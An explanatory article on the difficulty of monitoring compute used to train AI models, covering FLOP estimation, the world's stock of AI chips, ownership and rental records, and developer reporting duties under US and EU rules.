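# Why it is hard to monitor computing used to train AI

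## What training compute is and what a monitor has to find out

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making an artificial intelligence (AI) model. To make one of the largest models, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips together for months. Since 2023, governments have written rules that depend on how much calculation the developer used. Monitoring training compute means finding out, from outside the developer, whether such a training run is taking place or has taken place, and how large it is. The monitor might be a regulator, a company that rents out the chips, or an inspector under a treaty. Telling what the chips are doing is harder than counting them, because the machines that train a language model can also serve a finished one to the public or simulate the climate.

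### Chips, clusters and rented time

"Compute" has no settled definition, according to Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, in the podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). People in the field use it to mean both the stock of machines and the amount of calculation a job requires.

Developers train large AI models on AI chips. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed to render images; Google designs its own, called the tensor processing unit (TPU). A large model needs far more calculation than one chip can do in a reasonable time, so developers connect many chips with a fast network to form a cluster, which works as a single system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Amazon cluster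 with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

Most AI developers rent this kind of computing from a cloud provider instead of owning the hardware. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market outside China. The provider runs the building and the hardware, the customer sends jobs over the internet, and the provider typically bills by the chip-hour, which is one chip used for one hour.

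Customers use the chips for two kinds of AI work, training and inference. A neural network is a long series of calculations that use adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the cluster passes data through the network, measures how wrong the output is, changes the parameters slightly, and repeats this a huge number of times. In inference, the parameters stay fixed and the finished model turns an input into an output, such as the answer to a question. Running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, according to Sastry and colleagues, while one training run uses thousands. But inference accounts for most AI compute in total because so many people use the finished models.

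### Counting the calculation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a measure of speed. The two differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour, and Heim told Wiblin and Harris that he had been fighting with newspapers over their use of the term. A chip's top speed depends on how many digits the numbers have, so it processes 8-bit numbers faster than 64-bit ones.

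For language models there is a simple rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on its model GPT-3, explains where the 6 comes from. For each token, the network first computes a prediction. This forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass then calculates how each parameter should change. It needs two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate results. Each set takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so together they add another 4 FLOP.

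GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Six times 175 billion times 300 billion is about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates the tokens of a text to one another, because attention typically took less than 10% of the total compute in models of the time.

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the same rule to more recent models, and some of its figures appear here alongside those for GPT-3.

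| Model | Parameters in use per token | Training tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 9 trillion | 5.4 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion (of 400 billion) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

Qwen3-8B took about five times as much compute to train as GPT-3, although it has less than a twentieth as many parameters, because its developers trained it on 120 times as many tokens. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to its training compute. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its parameters, and only those belong in the formula. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about thirty times too high. That error would wrongly put the model above a legal threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben,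 Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model could pose systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

An outsider rarely knows N or D. The outsider may know something about the hardware, and from that one can estimate the same quantity by multiplying the number of chips, the time, the top speed of a chip and the utilisation, which is the share of the top speed that the job in fact reaches. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, works through the case of the image model ImageGPT, whose developer reported about 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an older Nvidia GPU:

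2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At the same speed and utilisation, training GPT-3 would take about 97,000 chip-days. That is 1,000 V100s running for fourteen weeks, or 10,000 running for ten days.

Utilisation is the uncertain number in this calculation. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for large training runs, so someone who knows only the chips and the hours could be wrong by a factor of 1.7 even within that normal range. The chips' top speed still sets a firm upper limit on how much computing a job can use. Sastry and colleagues point out that a data-centre operator can rule out the training of some models from that limit alone.

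### Why regulators look at compute

The general case for governing AI through compute starts from the observation that developers have made models more capable by using more compute to train them. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) estimate that the compute used for leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. If every developer of a leading model needs large amounts of compute, a government that wants to learn about such models or limit them can monitor compute.

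Compute is easier to monitor and control than data, algorithms or research talent. Anyone can copy data and algorithms with almost no effort, and nobody can take them back after publication. Chips are physical objects, and a large cluster of them needs a big building and a heavy power supply, so outsiders can usually find it. The owner can refuse someone access or cut it off, and a chip fully busy with one user's job cannot do another's. Inspectors can also count chips and look up their speed, but they have no similar way to measure a research team's talent.

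The supply of these chips also depends on a few firms. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for designing data-centre GPUs at over 90%. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Heim said that chips will remain physical and countable, but that the industry's concentration is a "state of affairs" that could change, though he did not expect it to soon.

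There are good objections to relying on training compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took, so monitoring only very large runs would miss a dangerous specialised model of that size. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, and better chips keep reducing the price of that compute. Erben and colleagues think that the link between capability and the compute used in pre-training (the first and usually largest phase of training) has weakened, partly because developers now get gains from letting a finished model calculate for longer before it answers. They would use compute thresholds only to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models at a given time, though they still regard training compute as the best proxy available before a model's release.

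In 2026, regulators in the EU and California want information about training runs, but their compute thresholds rely on developers' own reports, as the forum post *FLOP Around and Find Out* notes. Cloud providers also want this information because they may have to do the checking. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a scheme in which developers notify a government before a very large run and providers confirm the notification before they hand over the chips. States considering an agreement to limit AI development need the information most, since none of them would rely on a rival's own report.

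### Four questions

A monitor has to find out where the chips are, who is using them, how much calculation a job takes, and what the job is. Sastry and colleagues propose a registry of chips to track location and ownership, and reports from cloud providers to identify users and how much computing they use. They are less confident about identifying the workload, meaning the job that a set of chips is running. They write that it is "not always legible", because a chip receives only a long sequence of very low-level instructions.

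A monitor can know where computing took place, who used it and roughly how much they used, and still not know whether anyone trained a model. Suppose a provider rents 10,000 V100s in a known building to a company whose identity it has checked, and the company uses them for ten days. That is enough computing to train GPT-3. It is also enough for an already trained GPT-3 to process about 900 billion tokens for its users, because inference needs only the forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The company could also have used the chips to run a physics simulation.

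Cloud companies have commercial reasons not to see what their customers run. Netflix uses Amazon's machines although Amazon sells a rival video service, and Heim told Wiblin and Harris that Netflix trusts encryption to keep Amazon from seeing what it does there. The provider learns how many chips a customer uses and for how many hours. Measuring devices on the hardware would add some information, but the UN brief says that tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors cannot attest to internal information about the computation. The Board does list the split of compute between training and inference among the things that outsiders could verify now or in the near future. However, the methods it names for this include audits, records that are hard to falsify and protection for whistleblowers, so much of its optimism depends on access to the developer or its staff.

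It is possible to measure how much computing a job uses without learning what the job is. *FLOP Around and Find Out* estimated the FLOP of 88 variants of a small language-model training job, run on two V100s, from outside signals such as power draw, without looking at the code. On variants not used to tune the estimator, the median error was 10.4%, which is close enough to be useful. But every job in the test was a training job, and the monitoring program counted any sustained stretch of chip use above 5% as a workload. In a real data centre, someone would first have to establish that the job was training.

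A monitor must tell AI apart from other computing. Sastry and colleagues note that most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware and run AI and non-AI jobs in the same place, so a satellite image of the building reveals little about what it is being used for. A monitor that gets this wrong could accuse climate scientists of secretly training a model, or believe a developer who passes off AI training as climate science. Even a monitor that correctly identifies AI training may not know whether the law covers the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses 10²³ FLOP, together with an ability to generate language, images or video, to help identify a general-purpose model. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a specialised weather-forecasting model falls outside the rules even above that figure.

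Among AI workloads, the monitor must also distinguish training from inference, or it will flag every popular chatbot. One physical difference is that training includes a backward pass, which inference lacks. Heim and colleagues add that a cluster serving customers needs constant internet traffic, while a cluster in training typically reads data from on-site storage.

Training has become harder to distinguish from inference because many developers now follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring method grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the arithmetic for this phase. Per parameter and per token, producing the answers takes 2 FLOP, comparing them with a fixed reference copy of the model takes another 2, and adjusting the parameters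 takes the usual 6. So 4 of every 10 FLOP in this phase go to forward passes alone, the same arithmetic the model performs when it answers a customer.

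## How small a share of the world's computing one training run takes

One way to judge how hard a training run is to notice is by its share of the world's computing. For the largest models, that share has risen, because training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips. In 2020, it was roughly right, for one meaning of "larger", that a model 200 times larger than the largest existing one could use under 0.5% of worldwide cloud compute. A developer could then have gone far beyond any existing model and hardly changed the world's total. The estimate is wrong for the largest models now.

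The share is a simple fraction:

share = run FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds)

A training run's share of the world's computing is the amount of calculation the run needs divided by all the calculation that a chosen set of chips could do in a chosen period. The choice of chips and period can change the answer by a factor of several hundred.

### GPT-3 and the meaning of "larger"

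GPT-3 was one of the largest models of 2020, and 200 times its 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP is 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For this to be 0.5% of a year's supply, the world's cloud would have to deliver 1.26 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, or about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s without a pause. Nvidia's A100, the company's most advanced AI chip at the time, reached 163 teraFLOP/s (163 trillion FLOP per second) in real training, a figure that already allows for utilisation. So the cloud would need about 2.45 million A100s:

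6.3 × 10²⁵ ÷ (2.45 million × 163 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 0.5%

The world probably had fewer than that. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 148,000 A100s in February and March 2022. At that pace it would sell about 0.9 million in a year, and the run would take 1.4% of the computing those chips could do in the following year. Counting older Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs would lower the share somewhat. The estimate is therefore right to within a factor of about three, if "200 times larger" means 200 times the compute.

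But "200 times larger" could also mean 200 times the parameters. If a developer trains such a model on the same data as GPT-3, the compute grows 200 times, to 0.5% of the cloud's yearly supply in the calculation above. If the developer also uses 200 times as many tokens, the compute grows 200 × 200 = 40,000 times, to 1.26 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is the whole yearly supply.

In 2020 there was some reason to expect the smaller number. OpenAI's equations that year for the least compute needed to train a language model of a given size had training data growing much more slowly than parameters. Lohn and Musser (2022) used these equations to project the compute for two future models in *AI and Compute*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would need 7,600 GPUs for a year. One with 100 trillion parameters, 571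 times as many as GPT-3, would need 83,000. A model with 200 times GPT-3's parameters falls between the two, at roughly 20,000 GPUs and 10²⁶ FLOP.

This is the closest published calculation to the 0.5% estimate. Lohn and Musser thought about 35 million AI accelerators (their word for AI chips) went into data centres each year, so 83,000 GPUs was only 0.2% of a year's supply. However, researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that data matters more, relative to parameters, than OpenAI's equations implied (noted in Heim's reading list, *Transformative AI and Compute*). Developers have since trained on far more text, so the low projection is a poor guide to what a model of that size would need.

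The table gives the share of a year's supply for each version of the run. Every chip runs at 163 teraFLOP/s.

| Model with 200 times GPT-3's parameters | 35 million accelerators (Lohn and Musser) | 2.45 million A100s | About 0.9 million A100s (a year's sales at the early 2022 pace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data as GPT-3: 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.04% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Data grown by OpenAI's 2020 equations: about 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.06% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
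| 200 times the data: 1.26 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7% | 100% | 280% |

### CSET's projection of a model that needs every chip

The brief that put a 100-trillion-parameter model at 0.2% of the yearly supply also projected that by December 2025 a single model would need every GPU in every data centre for three years if training compute kept growing as it had since 2012. Lohn and Musser published this projection in January 2022 to show that the growth could not last. They expected the trend to break within two or three years at most, and thought it might have broken already.

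The growth rate comes from OpenAI, whose researchers found in 2018 that the compute used to train the most demanding models doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year. On this trend, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days, about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (One petaFLOPS-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.) After four more years of the same growth, the largest model would need about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

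They built up the supply of chips from sales figures:

- The industry shipped 123 million GPUs of all kinds in the second quarter of 2021, and Nvidia's share was about 15%, or roughly 75 million a year.
- Nvidia earned 37% of its revenue from data centres, so they assumed that 37% of its units, about 28 million, went there.
- Nvidia reportedly had 80% of the data-centre market, which makes about 35 million accelerators a year from all firms.

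They also assumed that a chip lasts three years and that every one of them runs constantly at 163 teraFLOP/s.

The weak step is the one from revenue to units. A data-centre GPU costs far more than a gaming card, so 37% of the revenue comes from a much smaller share of the chips. Lohn and Musser acknowledged this in a footnote, and Epoch's figures suggest how large the error was, since 35 million is about 40 times a year's A100 sales at the early 2022 pace. (The comparison is rough, because the 35 million included weaker chips meant for inference.)

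The error hardly affects the projection. Because demand doubles every 3.4 months, 40 times fewer chips would bring the breaking point forward by only about 18 months, to the middle of 2024. The error affects the 0.2% figure much more, since 83,000 GPUs is about 9% of a year's supply of 0.9 million A100s.

Lohn and Musser also projected that the cost of training the largest model would exceed the United States' gross domestic product by June 2026 if the price of compute stayed constant. If the compute available for a dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass that level in May 2027.

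The trend of doubling every 3.4 months did break, and Heim warns in his reading list that the figure is out of date. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for the most notable models of all kinds. The largest training run that Epoch knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was for Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025. If the old trend had continued, the largest run would have used roughly 3,000 times as much compute by that December.

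Lohn and Musser were right about the trend, but they also concluded that progress would have to rely more on better algorithms and hardware than on using ever more compute. The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. A later CSET report, *Scaling AI*, again found signs that compute growth was slowing for the largest models. But Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, and slightly more than the roughly 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP needed for the 100-trillion-parameter model that Lohn and Musser had priced at over $2 billion.

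Lohn and Musser compared the cost of future training runs with the Apollo programme, which took 2.2% of US GDP a year, and thought spending on that scale unlikely. Investors have since spent on that scale, though not on one model. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. This pays for training and inference at all AI companies, so the stock of chips is now much larger than any one run needs.

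### The same calculation with today's chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's top speed with 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The estimates cover chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, and do not subtract chips that have worn out. Most of them could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

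By the end of 2025 these firms had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Not all of them were running, because a cloud company has to install a chip before anyone can use it. The cloud provider CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. About 16 million were operating at the end of the year if the delay was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, and over 90 days, which is a plausible length for a large training run, Grok 4's share comes to:

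5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (16 million × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 1%

A run 200 times larger would need 10²⁹ FLOP. That is twice what all 16 million H100-equivalents could do in 90 days, so the run would occupy all of them for six months. If "200 times larger" referred to the number of parameters and the training data grew in proportion, the run would take 400 times the world's 90-day supply. Half a percent of that supply would not be enough even for Grok 4.

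A training run 200 times larger than GPT-3's would now take only 0.13% of the world's computing supply. Developers have already done runs well beyond that size.

The 1% could easily be 0.5% or 2%:

- Major developers now often train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A run that used them throughout could take as little as 0.5%.
- The 40% describes chips in the middle of a training run, but at any moment many chips are idle, in reserve or waiting between jobs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes 20% for China's whole stock, within a range of 10–30%. If the world's chips do half as much work as the formula allows, the run makes up 2% of the work they in fact do.
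- The stock has grown since 2025. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the computing capacity of all AI chips sold rose 2.6-fold in a year. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the same figures, gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Starting from about 12 million in mid-2025, that makes roughly 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026, and Grok 4's share of them is about 0.5%.

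That last comparison is between a training run from 2025 and chips from 2026, and developers have probably done larger runs since. Epoch has little data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025. Until then, the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year, while Epoch estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If those rates continued, the largest run's share of the world's AI compute would grow by half or more each year.

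A single run's share of the world's chips cannot keep growing for long, because the run would eventually need all of them. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that about 100 million H100-equivalents might be available for a single run by 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. The low end would allow a run of 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 200 times the computing used to train Grok 4. Even that run would use more chips than the whole world was running at the end of 2025.

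### Which computers to count

"Worldwide cloud compute" could mean every server that cloud companies rent out, including the many that host websites and databases and have no AI chips. Including those servers makes a training run look tiny as a share of all machines. It reduces the run's share of total calculation much less, because an ordinary processor is ten to a thousand times slower than an AI chip at machine learning, according to a 2020 CSET report that Heim summarises. If there were ten ordinary processors for every AI chip, including them would cut the run's share of the machines elevenfold but its share of the calculation by at most half. Nobody could train a leading model on ordinary processors in a reasonable time, so a monitor has little reason to include them.

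One could also measure the stock by how many users it can serve. Li estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips have more and faster memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up half of the computing capacity in mid-2026 but about 73% of the capacity for running agents. A training run that occupied 1% of the world's FLOP/s, all of it on Blackwell chips, would therefore take up about 1.5% of the capacity for running agents.

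For a monitor it is more useful to compare the run with the chips of one country, company or building. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 90 days of work for about 160,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation. ChinaTalk puts China's whole stock at 2.7 or 2.8 million, from two separate estimates, one based on chip supply and the other on demand. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, from 1.74 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI down to 615,000 at xAI. OpenAI's figure could be anywhere between 1.25 and 2.19 million. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which it built for the AI company Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. A typical AI data centre has around 100,000, according to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*

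| Chips in the comparison | H100-equivalents | Share that a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run takes for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold by mid-2026 | 31 million | 0.5% |
| AI chips operating at the end of 2025 | 16 million | 1% |
| China's stock | 2.7 million | 6% |
| OpenAI's compute | 1.74 million | 9% |
| The New Carlisle data centre | 700,000 | 23% |
| xAI's compute | 615,000 | 26% |
| A typical AI data centre | 100,000 | 160% |

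A typical data centre could still do the run, but it would need about 145 days.

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Fairwater could do 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, almost enough to train Grok 4. In the 90 to 100 days OpenAI spent training GPT-4, the site could have done about 70 such runs. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to be able to do more than twice as many runs as Fairwater by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be able to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

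### What a small share means for detection

Nobody could find a secret training run by adding up the world's chips and looking for a gap. Even if Epoch knew the operating stock to within 5%, which is far more precise than it claims to be, the uncertainty would be 800,000 H100-equivalents, five times what Grok 4's training run needed.

A run that uses a small share of the world's chips is still physically large. Based on the OpenAI and New Carlisle figures for power per H100-equivalent, 160,000 H100-equivalents draw roughly 175 to 250 megawatts. The chips also have to work closely together. According to Lohn and Musser, Microsoft and Nvidia trained the 530-billion-parameter model Megatron-Turing on 4,480 GPUs, with each copy of the model spread over 280 GPUs and eight copies working on different data at the same time. Because the chips exchange results so often, a developer cannot easily split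 a large run into small pieces across the world's data centres. An inspector checking individual sites would be looking for a run that fills a typical AI data centre for months.

An inspector would have more trouble finding a training run inside a company that already does a lot of AI work. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 9% of OpenAI's compute for three months. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving users and R&D, and Epoch found that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides the final training runs. Large training jobs are ordinary there, and one more could replace experiments without changing the company's total compute use. The inspector would have to account for chip-hours within the company's own clusters to find it.

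Smaller runs are much harder to find, and the law covers some of them. A run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3,200 H100-equivalents for 90 days. That is 0.02% of the world's operating stock and about 3% of a typical AI data centre, so the run would be easy to overlook next to other jobs. By Lee's figures, the whole Fairwater site could finish it in less than a day.

The same fractions limit how many runs there can be. If one run takes 1% of the world's AI chips for 90 days, the world can complete at most 100 such runs in that time. For runs at the EU threshold, the limit is about 5,000. Only owners or large renters of chips can carry out the 1% runs, and five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

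Monitors would have to watch more than the best-known developers. By Epoch's middle estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI together used about 6.1 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents. Others had the remaining 10 million or so, for work such as recommending posts and videos, generating images and running smaller companies' language models. If those 10 million were all in large enough clusters, they could do about 60 training runs the size of Grok 4's at once.

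## What purchase and rental records reveal, and what laws add

The manufacturer of an AI chip often sells it to a firm that assembles servers. A data-centre owner buys the server and may rent it to a customer, who decides which job to run. The companies involved record each sale or rental but keep most of these records private. Outsiders can use the published records to name the owners of most of the world's AI chips and estimate how many the largest users have, but they can rarely tell what any of the chips are used for. Governments have responded mainly by making developers report large training runs, but they have few ways to check the reports.

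### From the manufacturer to the owner

The best public record of the world's AI chips is the revenue that vendors report. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (which supplies Google's TPUs) record a sale when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer. That customer may be a server assembler, as Epoch AI notes in its guide to chip ownership, so readers cannot tell from sales figures who will run the chips. They cannot tell in which country the chips will run either, and large American companies often build data centres abroad.

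Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google alone owns about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, while Chinese companies together own just over 5%. Epoch estimates ownership by combining chip vendors' sales figures with company disclosures, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres.

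That 5% is about 1 million H100-equivalents, well under half of ChinaTalk's estimate for China's stock. Epoch's figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, which could explain some of the difference. Epoch cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. That many chips would barely change the world total, but it is several times the number needed for a training run at the EU's threshold.

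The remaining owners are hard to list. They include dozens of smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, businesses that buy their own chips to keep their data private, and research organisations such as the US national laboratories. Projects supported by governments outside the US accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although companies seem to own most of these projects.

A monitor with a complete list of owners would still not know where the large clusters are, and public records of clusters are much less complete than records of sales. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* comes from company announcements, web searches and the Top500, a list of fast computers that relies on voluntary submissions. It covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes only about half of the systems used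 for the 25 largest known training runs, so a monitor could not rely on it to find a secret one. Google's machines are among those with poor coverage, because Google keeps most of its TPUs for itself and publishes little about where it installs them.

### From the owner to the customer

A rental leaves a contract and invoices, which only the cloud company and its customer normally see. Investor filings make some of this information public, usually without names. CoreWeave's filing for the first quarter of 2026 attributes 45% and 20% of its $2 billion revenue to two unnamed customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses other evidence to conclude that they are almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia's annual report mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that rents a meaningful amount of computing from Nvidia's customers. Epoch thinks this is OpenAI, partly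 because OpenAI describes itself in those words.

The customer on the contract may also rent the chips to someone else. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. SpaceX, which has bought xAI, agreed in May 2026 to rent Anthropic all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 GPUs. Google, which rents chips to Anthropic, has a contract for another 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX. An investigator who relied on a list of owners from early 2026 would now attribute many of these chips to the wrong AI developer.

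Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch has to infer the number from other evidence, and the quality of that evidence varies a lot:

- OpenAI published the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch converts this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents from the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.
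- Anthropic's capacity, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing as OpenAI did that year, although the memo gives it about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Google's and Amazon's chips.
- Google has said that about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, but that half includes some use of its own Gemini models. Epoch estimates that Google DeepMind gets between a third and two-thirds of the total.
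- Meta does not publish how it divides its chips between its AI lab and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch gives the lab between 33% and 81%, and calls its own estimate "vibe-sy".

The table compares what each company owned at the end of 2025 with what its AI developers used. The figures for Google and Meta count chips sold to them, some of which they had not yet installed.

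| Company | H100-equivalents owned | H100-equivalents used for its AI models and research |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 1.58 million |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 1.0 million |
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 million |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 million |
| xAI | about 550,000 | 615,000 |

OpenAI was probably the largest user of computing among the five, and it owned almost none of what it used. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used about 20–30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many of the chips already sold were running. The estimate also depends on what counts as use. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total. Epoch leaves those chips out because OpenAI neither pays for them nor controls them.

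### From the customer to the job

The provider has technical data on the running jobs as well as the chip-hours on the bill, but it does not normally publish that data. The customer knows which team ran which job, but companies almost never publish this. Some do disclose enough about their spending for a rough breakdown.

Half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 reportedly went to research, at a cost of about $8 billion, and the other half went to inference. Research had taken a larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training. But final training runs are only a small part of research computing.

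Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research computing spending that goes to final training runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending on research computing when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu converted the training FLOP of each company's released models to chip-hours, multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and compared the result with the disclosed spending. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate of OpenAI's share in 2024 was 9.6%. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, and models that the companies never released.

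The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of the company's estimated training cost comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that model, the figure would be about 12%. All three figures are also shares of spending rather than of FLOP, and the two can differ because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

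OpenAI spent a reported $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024, and about $500 million of it, or 7%, paid for the final training runs. A monitor who had seen every invoice would know that OpenAI was a huge customer but would still have to work out which 7% of the spending went to those runs.

### Reports from developers

A developer knows how much computing its training run will take, so the simplest legal remedy is to make the developer report it. The United States tried this first, with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, including the results of safety tests. Companies also had to report the location of any cluster with a top speed above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about that of 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

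In principle, the government could have compared the two sets of reports and questioned owners of large clusters who had declared no training runs. But the comparison would have missed some runs. A cluster at the reporting limit could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days at 40% utilisation. One a third of that size could do it in 90 days, and its owner would not have had to report the cluster. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

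The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and remains in force. A developer must notify the European Commission, with evidence, within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. Makers of smaller general-purpose models must also keep a record of the computing, time and energy used for training, and give it to the Commission on request. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

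It is debatable when a developer "knows" it will pass the threshold. According to Erben and colleagues, a company planning its data centre, three to twelve months before training, typically has only a rough idea of the model's size. By one to three weeks before training, it has typically finished its small-scale tests and reserved the chips, so it can estimate the total computing with confidence. Erben and colleagues think the notification period should start around then. If a developer becomes certain one week before training starts and takes the full two weeks allowed, the Commission will hear about the run a week after it began. A developer that keeps updating one model may never have a clear starting date.

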